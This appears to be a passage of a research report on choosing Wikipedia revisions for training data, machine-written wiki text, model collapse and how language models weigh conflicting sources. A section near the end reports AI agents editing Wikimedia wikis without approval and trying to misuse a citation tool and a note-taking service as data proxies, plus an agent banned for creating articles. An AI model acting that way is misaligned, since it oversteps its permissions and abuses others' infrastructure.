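The right threshold also depends on what happens to a flagged edit. Automoderator is a Wikimedia tool that reverts high-risk edits automatically. According to a notice on Wikimedia Phabricator, engineers could not set thresholds in advance for the tool's multilingual model because its performance varies too much by language. Administrators must choose a value between 0.85 and 1, and the engineers advise them to start high. A dataset developer can use a lower threshold, because rejecting a version for a training set does not remove anyone's work from the wiki.

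### Four ways to choose a version

Once a developer has some evidence about which revisions are bad, there are several rules for choosing one to save. On the minister's page, four simple ones give three different results:

| Rule | Version chosen | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Newest revision | 23:50 | "demoted" to health |
| Newest revision still standing 24 hours later | 18:00 | "moved" to health |
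| Text displayed longest in the past week | Old version | Still finance minister |
| Newest revision below a revert-risk threshold | 23:50 | "demoted" to health |

#### The newest revision

Like an ordinary snapshot, the software takes whatever text is current, in this case at midnight. This captures the most recent facts without extra work, but it also saves the word "demoted", which lasted only another 20 minutes. The result depends entirely on timing. A snapshot at 09:01 would have included the claim that the minister had resigned, and one at exactly 14:00 could have contained no article at all.

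#### The newest revision still standing 24 hours later

The developer lists the revisions saved by midnight, then waits until the following midnight. The software then chooses the newest listed revision that nobody reverted within 24 hours after it was saved. It skips the "demoted" revision, which someone reverted at 00:20, and chooses the 18:00 version.

A publisher could get a similar result with a holding period, but with this method the developer can wait without the publisher's help. The developer needs the edit history from after the snapshot, however. If the history ended at midnight, the newest version the software could accept would be the old one, which had already stood for 24 hours.

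This rule does best here partly because an editor objected quickly. If nobody had changed "demoted" for two days, the rule would have chosen the version with that word. It would also have kept that version if the repair had been partial and the software only compared checksums.

#### The text displayed longest in the past week

The software groups identical versions by checksum, adds up how long each was displayed during the 168 hours before midnight, and selects the version with the highest total. The old version was displayed for 161 hours and 56 minutes, and the accurate update for 5 hours and 50 minutes.

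This rule filters out brief vandalism very well, but it also filters out recent news. If someone had applied it to Michael Jackson's article on the night he died, the saved copy would have described him as alive. The update would have to stay up for about three and a half days before it overtook the old version.

Small improvements also cause a problem. When someone corrects a comma, the page gets a new checksum and its display time is counted from zero again, even though every fact is the same. On a page with hundreds of edits a day, the chosen version might be whichever one was up when few editors were active. Adding up the display time of each sentence would avoid this, but it requires comparing the text of the revisions.

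#### The newest revision below a revert-risk threshold

The software checks the revisions from newest to oldest and picks the first one whose risk score is below the threshold. Suppose the false resignation scores 0.91, the blanking 0.98, the update 0.40 and the rewording 0.20. The rewording scores low because an experienced editor made it. With the German threshold of 0.56, the software accepts "demoted".

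The rule can reject a bad edit before any editor has reacted to it. If the snapshot had been taken at 09:01, the rule would have rejected the false resignation and gone back to the old version. But it can also reject good edits. If an unregistered editor had made the 18:00 update and the model had scored it 0.70, the rule would have gone back to the old version for a 23:00 snapshot and missed the minister's new job.

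A revert-risk score rates a single edit, but a training set needs a whole page. If a bot had tidied a date at 09:02 while the page still contained the false claim that the minister had resigned, the bot's edit would have had a low score. A snapshot taken moments later would therefore have included that revision, along with the false claim. The software also has to check whether an earlier high-risk edit is still part of the page.

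For a monthly training file, the 24-hour rule seems the best default because a day's delay matters little and gives real editors a chance to object. Revert risk is more useful for services that refresh every few minutes. It could also serve as a second check on quiet pages, where a day without a revert may only mean that nobody looked.

### The signals from Wikimedia Enterprise

Wikimedia Enterprise's *More Data with every Article Revision and Probability of Revert* describes several fields that come with each revision, so a developer doesn't have to calculate all of this from raw histories. The revert-risk field gives a probability that the edit will be reverted and a yes-or-no prediction. The company suggests using the field to decide whether to take the latest edit "or wait for the next revision".

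The breaking-news field marks articles about major events whose text is likely to keep changing. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Breaking News {Content Integrity}* describes it as a model for detecting sudden spikes in editing. The engineers planned at first to apply it to new entries for 24 hours. Such a flag would miss an old biography whose subject is suddenly in the news, such as the minister's, or a crisis that lasts for weeks. When the flag appears, a developer could skip the page and take it from the next month's snapshot.

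The noindex field shows whether Wikipedia is asking search engines not to list a page. New articles stay unlisted until a volunteer reviews them or 90 days pass, so a listed article may not have been reviewed. A developer who excludes unlisted pages would avoid many unreviewed articles, but could also miss a good new article about a recent event.

Maintenance tags, so far available only for English Wikipedia, count editors' warnings in an article about missing citations, lack of neutrality, unclear passages and outdated text. The change over time is probably more informative than the total. If neutrality warnings on the minister's page rise from zero to three in one evening, a dispute has probably begun, whereas three warnings that have been there for years may only mean that nobody has dealt with them.

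Finally, the visibility field shows whether Wikipedia has hidden a revision's text, for example because it contains private information or extremely offensive language. A dataset built from an older copy of the full histories may still contain text that the community later removed from public view.

Wikimedia Enterprise says that these signals are not "value judgements" about good and bad edits, and that no AI decides whether the content is accurate or true. In a longer explanation, it cites Wikipedia's principle of "verifiability, not truth". Editors ask whether a reliable source supports a statement, so a wrong death toll from a respected newspaper can pass every check. Wikimedia Enterprise also says there that one revision can't establish much trust, even if the most trusted editor made it, and that trust grows only as other editors revise the page.

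An example in that explanation shows the difference between revert risk and quality. A user with 1,632 edits tried to simplify a cell in the summary box of the article on the 2024 Summer Olympics. The model put the risk of a revert at 72% and predicted that the edit would be reverted. The edit's description reads like routine tidying, though the edit may well have been poor. A developer who treated the score as a measure of truth would have rejected the whole page because of a formatting change.

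### What it costs

Full edit histories are very large because Wikimedia stores the complete text of every revision. Flöck and colleagues report that English Wikipedia's history was about 12 terabytes in late 2016, and that tracking every word took 25 days on a server with 20 processor cores. The resulting dataset was 763 gigabytes before compression.

Storing only what changed between revisions saves most of the space. Ferschke, Zesch and Gurevych (2011), in *Wikipedia Revision Toolkit*, reduced an earlier English Wikipedia edit history by 98%, from 5,470 gigabytes to 96. To avoid reconstructing a text from thousands of small changes, they kept a full copy of every thousandth revision. Their software could also rebuild Wikipedia as it stood at any chosen moment, which a developer would need in order to correct an old snapshot.

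A wiki reconstructed from its public edit history leaves out pages that administrators have since deleted, because deletion also removes their history from the public files. Most of those pages are spam or duplicates, so leaving them out usually improves the training data. But two developers who reconstruct the wiki as of the same date can get slightly different results if they do it in different years.

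A developer can apply any of the four rules with just a list of revision times, checksums and risk scores, then fetch only the chosen version's text. Only the methods that track words or sentences need many full texts for each page, and the developer could limit those methods to pages that changed in the weeks before the snapshot.

Waiting also makes the text older. A day hardly matters for a monthly file, but a rule that often goes back several days removes recent facts from the pages where people have been adding them.

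Bad text that nobody has reverted is harder to filter out. A hoax on an obscure page can survive for years because few people read it, and its age then makes it look reliable. Text from a language model can also survive and look reliable if it is fluent enough that no one thinks to question it.

### When editors do not agree

An edit war can produce no stable version. If two sides keep restoring their own texts, matching checksums marks both as reverted, because each appears between two copies of the other. The 24-hour rule then selects the version from before the dispute. That version may be neutral, but if the dispute is about how to describe a new event, it may not mention the event.

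Rules based on display time favour the faster side even more than an ordinary snapshot does. Suppose one side undoes every change within two minutes, while the other restores its text once an hour. The faster side's text is up for at least 58 minutes of every hour, so such a rule picks it every time. A small group that watches a page constantly could get its wording saved over the objections of many occasional editors.

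WikiTrust has some protection against this. It records the last three people who raised each word's reputation, and they can't raise it again until others have. An editor's influence also grows slowly, with the logarithm of reputation, so an editor with a reputation of 100 counts about twice as much as one with 10. But editors still earn reputation by making edits that last. If a well-organized group usually wins its arguments, its members will have high reputations, and a newcomer with better evidence will start with none.

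Software could use word histories to find the words that people keep deleting and restoring, then remove the disputed sentences that contain them. On the minister's page, that would remove the sentence about her new job, even though both editors agree that she changed jobs and are arguing only about the verb. Vandals could also get a true sentence removed by deleting it often enough to make it look disputed.

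Another option is to keep both versions with their dates. The training set could include both the 18:00 statement that she moved to health and the 23:50 statement that she was demoted. Alfonseca, Garrido and colleagues (2013) did something similar in *WHAD* with the summary boxes on English Wikipedia, extracting facts from old revisions and recording when each one appeared. They also had to study how to identify vandalism, because otherwise a false resignation would be dated and stored like a true fact.

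Dates work well for facts that change, such as who holds an office. They help less with a dispute over wording, where both descriptions refer to the same moment. Developers also usually remove near-duplicates, which would delete one of two almost identical pages, so they would have to exempt these pages or combine both statements in a single document. A model might also learn the statements without connecting them to their dates.

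It may often be simplest to use an older version of a disputed page until the dispute settles. This is reasonable for a long-established biography with one disputed paragraph. For a new article about an attack or a coup, which may have no undisputed older version, it could mean having no article for that month.

The later WikiTrust 2.0 project aimed to select good recent revisions automatically, beginning with especially important pages such as those on election candidates. Starting with a few thousand exposed pages would avoid most of the computation, but many of the errors in a snapshot are likely to be on quiet pages.

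### What published corpora do

No large pretraining corpus is known to choose its Wikipedia text by edit history, though developers don't always document every step. Johnson and colleagues describe the usual preparation steps, citing as an example the work behind Wiki-40B, a multilingual dataset from 2020. Neither those steps nor the length filter that Ai2 describes for Dolma 3 involves earlier versions of a page. The Common Pile and FineWiki, a more recent Wikipedia dataset from Hugging Face, probably also use whichever version of each page is in a snapshot.

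Nobody seems to have measured whether choosing better revisions improves a trained model. The studies of WikiTrust and the revert-risk models tested only how well software identifies bad edits. For a model like Olmo 3, the effect on general test scores would almost certainly be too small to detect. If 1% of the Wikipedia articles in its training data were damaged, replacing all of them would change at most about four in every million training tokens. A difference would be more likely to show up in questions about the facts that had been wrong, especially if few other documents mentioned them.

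## How much wiki text is written by language models, and does it harm training?

Filters based on reverts catch bad text only if an editor has reverted it. Editors often leave text from a language model in place because it is grammatical, sounds like an encyclopedia and usually has footnotes. A machine-written paragraph that stays up for 90 days will appear in two or three monthly snapshots.

Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, published in January 2026, gives the clearest account of what is wrong with such text. The non-profit trains students and other newcomers, and its programmes supply about 19% of new active editors on English Wikipedia. It used Pangram, a commercial detector of machine-written text, to check 3,078 articles that its participants had created since 2022. Pangram flagged 178, and about half the staff then spent a month checking those articles.

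They expected invented references but found them in only 7% of the flagged articles. More often, a plausible sentence cited a real and relevant source that did not contain the information. More than two-thirds of the flagged articles failed verification in this way, and in most of them nearly every cited sentence failed. Most of the edits that staff later removed had looked acceptable on a quick read.

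People also cite sources loosely. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2026) found that about 30% of the claims checked in the body of Wikipedia biographies had no support in their publicly accessible sources. One figure counts claims and the other counts articles, but "nearly every cited sentence" is clearly worse than 30%. A claim that fails verification may still be true, but neither an editor nor a dataset developer can tell whether it is.

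### Testing detectors on old text

Nobody knows for certain who wrote most new articles, so researchers test detectors on text written before language models were widely used. Anything a detector flags there is almost certainly a false alarm.

Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff made the best-known early estimate this way in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024). They ran two detectors, the commercial GPTZero and the open-source Binoculars, on 2,909 English articles created in August 2024. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged about 1% of articles from before March 2022. GPTZero flagged 5.36% of the new articles, or 4.36% after subtracting the 1% of false alarms.

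That subtraction assumes the detector catches every machine-written article. If it catches only a share s of them and wrongly flags a share f of human ones, then the true share p is:

p = (flagged share − f) / (s − f)

This gives a true share of 4.4% if GPTZero caught every machine-written article, 6.3% if it caught 70% of them, and 11.2% if it caught 40%. Brooks and colleagues did not try to estimate the detection rate, s, because they would have had to guess which models and prompts editors use and how much people rewrite the output, so they called their figure a lower bound.

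The overlap between the detectors is firmer evidence of a change. Both flagged the same 45 new articles, but they flagged no old article in common. If each wrongly flagged 1% of human-written articles, independently of the other, they would on average both flag fewer than one of the 2,909 new articles by accident. So very probably at least 1.5% of the new articles were machine-written, not counting any that the detectors missed.

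The old articles are an imperfect baseline, though. Binoculars measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models that were trained on Wikipedia, so an old article may look predictable because the models were trained on it. That would raise the false positive rate on old text and lead the researchers to set too strict a threshold, which would make their estimate too low.

#### What detectors miss

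Newer tests suggest that false alarms are now a smaller problem than missed machine-written text. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) reports that Pangram wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human-written scientific abstracts. But it missed 26.5% to 45.2% of abstracts that a language model had rewritten, depending on the field, and the miss rate varied a lot between model versions. A detector that works well this year may do worse on next year's models, so a falling share of flagged text does not necessarily mean people are using chatbots less.

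Detection is even weaker outside English. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, found that Binoculars caught only about 15% of the machine-written text in a multilingual test. Brooks and colleagues had found lower percentages of machine-written text in German, French and Italian Wikipedia than in English, but some of that difference may be text that detectors missed. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) reports that Pangram's own documentation excludes machine translations and reference sections from what the tool is meant to judge.

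### Estimates since 2024

The 178 articles that Pangram flagged for Wiki Education are 5.8% of the total, close to the 2024 figure. If Pangram missed machine-written articles at the same rate as it missed rewritten abstracts, the true share would be roughly 8% to 11%. That estimate may be too high, since a text written entirely by a chatbot is probably easier to detect than a human text that a chatbot has reworded.

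Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs*, studied existing articles instead of new ones and used word counts instead of a detector. Language models overuse some words, such as "crucial" and "additionally". The researchers had a model revise a set of Wikipedia's best articles and measured how much each word's frequency changed. If revision raises a word's frequency by a fraction r, and a share η of all text has gone through a model, the word's overall frequency should rise by η × r. For example, if revision triples a word's frequency (a rise of 200%) and the word has become 2% more common across Wikipedia, then η is 1%.

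Huang and colleagues combined many words, subtracted the trend from before 2023, and estimated about 1% for some subject categories by January 2025. The result depends on which words they chose. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) reports that a related method attributed 13.1% of review papers and 1.9% of other papers to language models, although these papers were written before such models were in use. Even with the earlier trend subtracted, the 1% estimate is smaller than both errors.

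Language models could have written 5% of new articles but only 1% of all text. English Wikipedia has about seven million articles and gains roughly 500 a day. If 10% of the articles created in the four years since ChatGPT's release were machine-written, and nobody had deleted any, they would make up about 1% of the encyclopedia. This estimate leaves out machine-written paragraphs in older articles, which nobody seems to have counted.

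There also seems to be no estimate for English Wikipedia as a whole in 2026. For the web in general, Visokay and colleagues analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl releases between 2019 and August 2026, correcting for false alarms and misses. They estimate that by the end of that period, about 24% of pages contained text written or edited by a language model. The share was growing by 8.1 percentage points a year, up from 4.6 in 2023 and 2024.

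The most heavily linked sites had the smallest share of machine-written pages, at 11.6%. That group includes Wikimedia's sites, but also WordPress, Yahoo and several hundred others, so the figure is not an estimate for Wikipedia. The correction is also imperfect. For 2019, when language models wrote almost nothing on the web, the method still gives estimates of 0.8% to 4.9%, depending on how well linked the sites were.

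| Source | Text measured | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|
| Brooks and colleagues | New English Wikipedia articles, August 2024 | At least 4.4% |
| Huang and colleagues | Existing English articles in some subjects, January 2025 | About 1% |
| Wiki Education | Participants' new articles, 2022 to mid-2025 | 5.8% flagged |
| Visokay and colleagues | Crawlable web pages, August 2026 | About 24% |

#### What people use it for

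Brooks and colleagues read the 45 articles that both detectors had flagged. Eight advertised something, such as a winery or an English estate that was for sale. Another eight pushed a view on a political subject. One editor changed the outcome of an Albanian conflict from "Mixed Results" to "Victory" and deleted supporting text, then an hour later created a new article about the conflict, which both detectors flagged. Wikipedia's editors have since removed that user's flagged pages and banned the account for using multiple identities.

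Others seemed to be written by knowledgeable people using a model as a writing aid, for example on fungi or American football players. One described an ongoing criminal case in India and warned readers to treat the accused as innocent until proven guilty. This mixture is awkward for news pages because a detector can flag an article as possibly written by a model, but it can't distinguish a careful summary from propaganda.

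### Rules and enforcement

Since August 2025, English Wikipedia editors have been able to nominate suspected machine-written articles for speedy deletion, which avoids the usual week of discussion. Nominated articles typically contain text addressed to a chatbot's user, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on", or references that do not exist. Later that year, the community adopted a guideline against using language models to generate new articles.

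In March 2026 it went further and prohibited the use of language models to generate or rewrite article text, with two exceptions. Editors may use a model to copyedit their own writing or to translate an article from another language's Wikipedia.

The translation exception matters more for training data because translations the community permits can spread an error from one edition to others. Brooks and colleagues found a prolific Italian editor with 57 flagged articles, all translated from French Wikipedia. If the French article has a wrong date, the Italian one probably does too, and training data that includes both repeats the error in what appear to be two separate sources.

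Software now helps with enforcement. One edit filter has checked for likely machine-written text since December 2025, and another for citations supplied by chatbots since September 2026. The English edition's visual editor has also warned people since September when they paste text containing a chatbot's hidden markers, and the other language editions got the same warning on October 8. People who remove the markers before pasting will presumably not see the warning.

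Nobody appears to have measured how much prohibited text still gets through, but editors catch some of it. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* describes an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision) that added articles on subjects including Constitutional AI before editors noticed and banned it. Even in 2024, most of the 45 doubly flagged articles already carried some warning from moderators or bots. But when Wiki Education proposed deleting several articles because a chatbot had made up their content, other editors withdrew the proposals.

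The best figures come from Wiki Education's own programmes. In the second half of 2025, it checked participants' edits almost as soon as they were made, emailed participants whose text was flagged by the detector Pangram, and removed flagged text from live articles. It had expected about 25% of participants to add machine-written text to articles, but only 5% did. Its follow-up, *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), puts flagged work at just above 10%, most of it in drafts and exercises, after a peak in spring 2025.

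The decline began before the March ban, so the ban can't have caused it. Unlike most newcomers, these editors also get training, quick warnings and staff who check their work. Wiki Education acknowledges that it has no good way to assess what Pangram misses. Some participants may have learned to get past the detector instead of giving up chatbots.

### The agent edits reported in October 2026

On October 5, 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation announced that AI agents had edited its wikis without the approval that bots need. The Foundation believes OpenAI operated the agents. According to Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026), which quotes the statement at length, none of the edits were on pages that general readers see. Almost all were tests in sandboxes, the areas of a wiki set aside for practice.

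A few edits changed the configuration of a citation tool. The Foundation believes that the agents were trying to use the tool as a proxy to fetch data from other sites through Wikimedia's servers. Muncaster (2026), in *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms*, adds that agents tried and failed to compromise a note-taking service for the same purpose. The volume of their queries to Wikidata may also have contributed to a partial outage in May.

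The Foundation found no evidence that anyone had compromised its systems or data. It published a list of the edits but said attributing them to OpenAI was difficult. OpenAI did not respond to questions from The Record, a security news site. The Record's report, Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, describes edits to "Wikipedia pages", a phrase that is easy to misread as meaning articles.

These edits almost certainly did no harm to training data, because developers normally discard pages that are not articles, including sandboxes. The incident matters more as a warning, since the Foundation fears that agents could make misleading edits at scale. Agents could add thousands of unsupported paragraphs in the evening it might take a volunteer with a chatbot to add a few, and could vary them enough to get past a filter that looks for repetition.

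### Small languages

Programs were writing Wikipedia articles long before chatbots existed. The first Wikipedia bot turned US census results into articles, and similar bots still write many of the articles in some editions by inserting facts from a database into a fixed sentence. *Machines in the Margins* (2025) reports that programs generated over half the articles in the Vietnamese and Serbo-Croatian editions, and that one user generated more than a million in Egyptian Arabic. Such articles may be accurate, but a model learns very little about a language from a thousand copies of the same sentence with different place names.

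The share of machine-written articles varies by subject. *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) checked articles on a set of concepts across many editions, and counted those that a bot had created or mostly edited, or that an editor had made with Wikipedia's translation tool. These made up 44 of 106 articles (41.5%) in Swahili, but only 13% in Vietnamese. The Vietnamese figure is far below the share for the whole edition, probably because people write the articles on major concepts while bots write about villages and species.

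#### What happens when someone cleans them

In *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*, Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues (2026) measured how much of this text ordinary cleaning removes from every edition except English. They applied three filters that developers normally reserve for messy web pages. The first deleted characters from scripts that don't belong to the language, the second deleted exact duplicates, and the third deleted articles that shared more than 85% of their content with another. Together the filters removed 29% of articles but only 12% of the text.

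The second filter alone removed almost 60% of the 33,819 articles in the edition written in Yorùbá, a West African language. Many of the deleted pages contained only the word *Ìtokasí*, meaning "reference", so the edition has far fewer real articles than pages, and it lost a much smaller share of its text than of its pages. Ai2's length filter would remove those one-word pages too.

The third filter mainly hit editions that bots had filled:

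| Edition | Articles before cleaning | Estimated share by bots | Removed as near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cebuano | 6.1 million | 99% | 80% |
| Swedish | 2.6 million | 68% | 47% |
| Vietnamese | 1.3 million | Over 50% | 58% |

Tatariya and colleagues then tested whether deleting the text made models perform worse. For each of 50 languages, they trained small models of about 10 million parameters on the raw edition and on the cleaned one, and had them sort texts by topic. Most scores differed by less than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The Cebuano score improved by 12% with cleaning, apparently because the bot articles had been removed.

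Less data usually makes a worse model, so they also trained models on random selections of the same size as the cleaned editions. Those models did noticeably worse, which is good evidence that the filters removed the less useful articles.

Cleaning did not always help. It removed more than half of the articles in Acehnese, an Indonesian language with only 13,000 of them, and the language's score in the topic test fell by 0.12. When the researchers adapted an existing multilingual model to Acehnese, the cleaned text scored 0.08 higher than the uncleaned text. A model already trained on other languages can apparently manage with less text if the text is good. In a third experiment, the researchers trained a multilingual model from scratch on 100 editions, and cleaning slightly lowered the scores on a test of logical inference for all but two languages.

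All of these models classify text rather than write it, and the tests measured general skill in a language, not whether the models had learned false facts. Removing duplicates is still the best-supported step for developers of models in small languages. It may also bring the text closer to ordinary usage. *Wiki Dumps to Training Corpora* (2026) found that heavy filtering of Serbian Wikipedia reduced the distance between its most common words and those of a general corpus from 0.72 to 0.27.

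Removing duplicates filters out bot-written text because bots repeat the same wording. Language models vary theirs, so the same filter would miss most of what they write. Labels would help, but *MegaWika 2* (2025) describes a multilingual dataset of Wikipedia articles and their sources that does not mark which articles a bot wrote. The paper notes that editors' use of language models now makes such a label harder to define.

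### An encyclopedia written by a model

In October 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia whose articles come from its Grok language model. The Wikipedian's *The Top Ten Wikipedia Stories of 2025* reports that early reviewers harshly criticized its dependence on Wikipedia, its invented facts and its political bias. In training data, Grokipedia can therefore act like a Wikipedia mirror site that also rewrites the articles. An article may repeat an error from its Wikipedia source and add new ones, and its wording may differ enough that software for removing near-duplicates keeps both pages.

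Grokipedia also lacks the protection of open editing. Readers can suggest corrections but can't change pages themselves, so it doesn't have thousands of volunteers reverting each other's edits, and developers can't use reverts to find bad versions of its pages.

In January 2026 The Guardian reported that ChatGPT had cited Grokipedia in answers to some of the newspaper's test questions. Those citations came from live lookup, so they don't show that any model trained on the site. No published pretraining corpus is known to list Grokipedia, and Olmo 3's web text can't contain it because that text ends in 2024. Grokipedia could enter newer corpora through web crawls. A developer could easily exclude the site by blocking its address, but copies and quotations on other sites would be harder to find.

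### Model collapse

The best-known fear about machine-written training text is model collapse, in which models get worse over many generations as they learn from the output of earlier models. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) demonstrated it with Wikipedia text in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned a small model on real articles, had it write a replacement dataset, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. Rare material disappeared first, and later generations produced repetitive nonsense.

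The severe version of this result depends on discarding all the human text at every generation. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data each time, the damage was minor.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, examined what happens when developers keep all the old data and add the new output to it. In a simple statistical model, if each generation's data replaces the last, the error after n generations is n times the error of the first. If the data accumulates, the error is at most this multiple of the first:

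1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n² < π²/6 ≈ 1.64

Each generation adds less error than the last because each new batch is a smaller part of a growing pool. However many generations follow, the error stays less than 65% above where it began. Similarly, small language models trained on children's stories got steadily worse when new data replaced the old, but not when it was added to the old.

Wikipedia is much closer to accumulation, since machine-written articles are added while old ones stay. Accumulation limits the damage but does not necessarily prevent it. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob et al., 2024) showed for a related class of statistical models that even 1% of poor synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. This result assumes that the synthetic data is wrong in a systematic way and that training treats it the same as the other data.

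None of these experiments included people who choose which output to publish and then correct or delete some of it, as Wikipedia's editors do. Developers also have language models rewrite web pages on purpose, which they would be unlikely to do if machine wording were harmful in itself. And Wikipedia makes up very little of a modern training set. Wikipedia is therefore very unlikely to cause collapse. The 24% of web pages in the latest crawl are a more serious reason to study collapse.

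### Invented facts

False statements can do harm in far smaller amounts than changes in style, particularly on subjects that few other documents cover. Chatbots are also most likely to invent details about those subjects. If someone uses a chatbot to write the first article on a local politician and it gets her former job wrong, there may be no other document that gives the correct one. Mirrors, translations and Grokipedia can then repeat the mistake.

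Preparing the text for training also removes the evidence that a claim is unsupported. A reader of the wiki page can check the cited source, but developers usually strip out footnotes along with the rest of the markup, so the training data contains the claim without its source.

Machine-written text can also cause problems after training. In simulations, Huang and colleagues found that Wikipedia text rewritten by a language model could be less useful to systems that look up articles to answer questions. When they replaced the human translations in a standard translation test with a model's output, one system's French score rose from 87.0 to 96.8, and the system overtook a rival. A developer who evaluates a model on contaminated wiki text could overestimate its skill because the model is familiar with machine style.

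No one seems to have trained the same language model with and without Wikipedia's machine-written articles, so the size of the harm is unknown. Running a detector over the corpus is one precaution that takes little effort, but its false-alarm rate matters a great deal when most articles are human-written. Suppose that 70,000 of seven million articles are machine-written and a detector catches 70% of them, or 49,000. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would also flag about 69,000 human-written articles. At Pangram's rate of one in 5,000, it would flag about 1,400.

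Deleting all text that a detector flags would still remove good articles by careful people. Wiki Education uses a flag only as a reason to check the text, and allows the text back if the editor can point to the source passage that supports each claim. A developer could use software to attempt the same check with a dataset such as *MegaWika 2*, which includes the cited sources. Such software makes mistakes too, and it can't check claims against sources that are offline or behind a paywall.

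A simpler method is to use revision dates. Revisions from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 contain almost no chatbot text. Olmo 3's Wikipedia text has a cutoff of March 2023, so it gets most of this benefit by accident. A developer could compare the current version of an article on a mineral, for example, with one from 2022 and keep the old one if the new material fails a check. This wouldn't work for an article about an event in 2026, because it has no version from before ChatGPT's release.

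## How should a model weigh sources on a political event that is still unfolding?

When an event is too new for its wiki page to have a trusted older version, a language model can judge a claim about it only by who made the claim, when they made it, and whether anyone else has confirmed it. The model can learn to use sources and dates during training if documents are labeled with them. It can check for confirmation while answering a question by comparing the pages it finds.

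### Source labels in training

Developers usually train a model on a document's text without its web address, so an encyclopedia article and a forum joke look like the same kind of document to the model. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a model can learn from a label how much to rely on a source.

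In one experiment, researchers replaced the names of famous people with meaningless aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra, and fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters on two kinds of text. The first kind was questions and answers about the aliases, including one that said xyz was a queen. The second was definitions that linked an alias to a person and began with one of two random strings. The definitions always matched the answers if they began with the first string and never if they began with the second.

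Next they trained the model on definitions of new aliases, without any questions and answers, so the string was the only clue to whether a definition was right. The model later answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions had begun with the reliable string. Nothing in the second round of training rewarded trusting those definitions more, so the model must have learned to do so in the first round.

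The effect was small. It was first noticeable in models with a billion parameters, and it weakened when the model processed more examples between updates. In one test, a third string that the model had never seen did better than the reliable one, and the researchers couldn't explain why. They also used only artificial data.

In a variation where the reliable string was right 95% of the time instead of always, the model relied on the string more than on whether a definition agreed with the other documents. A model that relied on Wikipedia's label in this way would learn more from its accurate articles, but also more from a vandalized one.

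Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tested source labels in realistic pretraining by putting each document's web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text. They left the labels out of the last 10% of training so that the model would also work without them. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens matched the average test score of an ordinary model trained on 240 billion.

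The labels also gave users some control. The model got 60.9% of the questions in a common-sense test right when the researchers put the address of a trivia site before them, and 53.6% when they used the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts.

Labels still helped when the researchers replaced the addresses with meaningless codes, so the labels seem mainly to group documents that belong together. The benefit therefore doesn't show that the model had learned which sites tell the truth. The tests measured general skills, not which of two conflicting sources the model would follow, and the researchers ran each experiment only once.

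A domain label also can't distinguish a vandalized wiki page from its repaired version, because both have the same address. A developer could instead label each page with how long its revision had stood when the snapshot was made, though no one seems to have tried this.

Labels can also do harm. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports that, in experiments on artificial languages, models trained with labels were worse at identifying the kind of text from a short prompt, though they caught up when prompts were longer. This may matter for questions about the news, which many people ask chatbots in a single short sentence.

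### Date labels

A statement can be true when someone writes it and false a month later. Ordinary pretraining mixes text from all periods, which makes it hard for a model to distinguish what was true from what is true now. *TiMoE* (2025) describes one remedy, training separate parts of a model on text from different periods.

Another approach is to train a series of models, each on text that ends at a different date. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) uses 26 versions of a model called ChronoGPT, with cutoffs on December 31 of each year from 1999 to 2024. The 2011 version can't have learned anything about 2012, which makes such models good for research. At 1.55 billion parameters, they are too small to compete with commercial chatbots.

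*Reading or Remembering?* also adds to the evidence from *Dated Data* that a model's official cutoff date can mislead. The official cutoff for OLMo 2, an earlier relative of Olmo 3, is December 2023, but documents from the committee that sets US interest rates stop appearing in its pretraining text after November 2022, 13 months earlier.

Models can also be wrong about what year it is. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) used verb tenses to measure which year a model treats as the present. Of 12 models, four matched the year of their training cutoff, seven lagged behind it and one was ahead. Two Llama models whose training data ran to December 2023 treated 2022 as the present. Such a model may describe a minister who left office in 2023 as the current one, even if its training data included news of her departure. Putting today's date in the prompt is an easy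 precaution.

### What models do when sources conflict

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, an early study of live lookup with conflicting pages, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave models pairs of real web passages with opposite answers to questions such as whether aspartame causes cancer, and recorded which passage the answer followed. Relevance to the question mattered most. Adding a line at the top saying the passage was about the question made models follow it noticeably more often, while adding scientific references had little effect or made them follow it less. However, the researchers didn't show the models where a passage came from or when it was published, so the models couldn't judge the source.

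For *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) invented people, buildings and organizations, wrote two versions of a fact about each, and showed models both versions, attributed to different invented sources. Eleven of the 13 open models they tested favored versions attributed to both government agencies and newspapers over those attributed to private individuals and social media users.

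Repetition overturned this preference. The researchers set a government agency's version against a version from social media, and presented the social media version in three ways:

| How the model saw the social media version | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| Two copies, from two different users | 33.9 points |
| Two copies, both from the same user | 30.0 points |
| One copy, attributed to two users | 6.2 points |

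Repeating the text influenced the models far more than having a second person vouch for it. When the social media version appeared twice, every model switched to it, even when both copies came from the same account.

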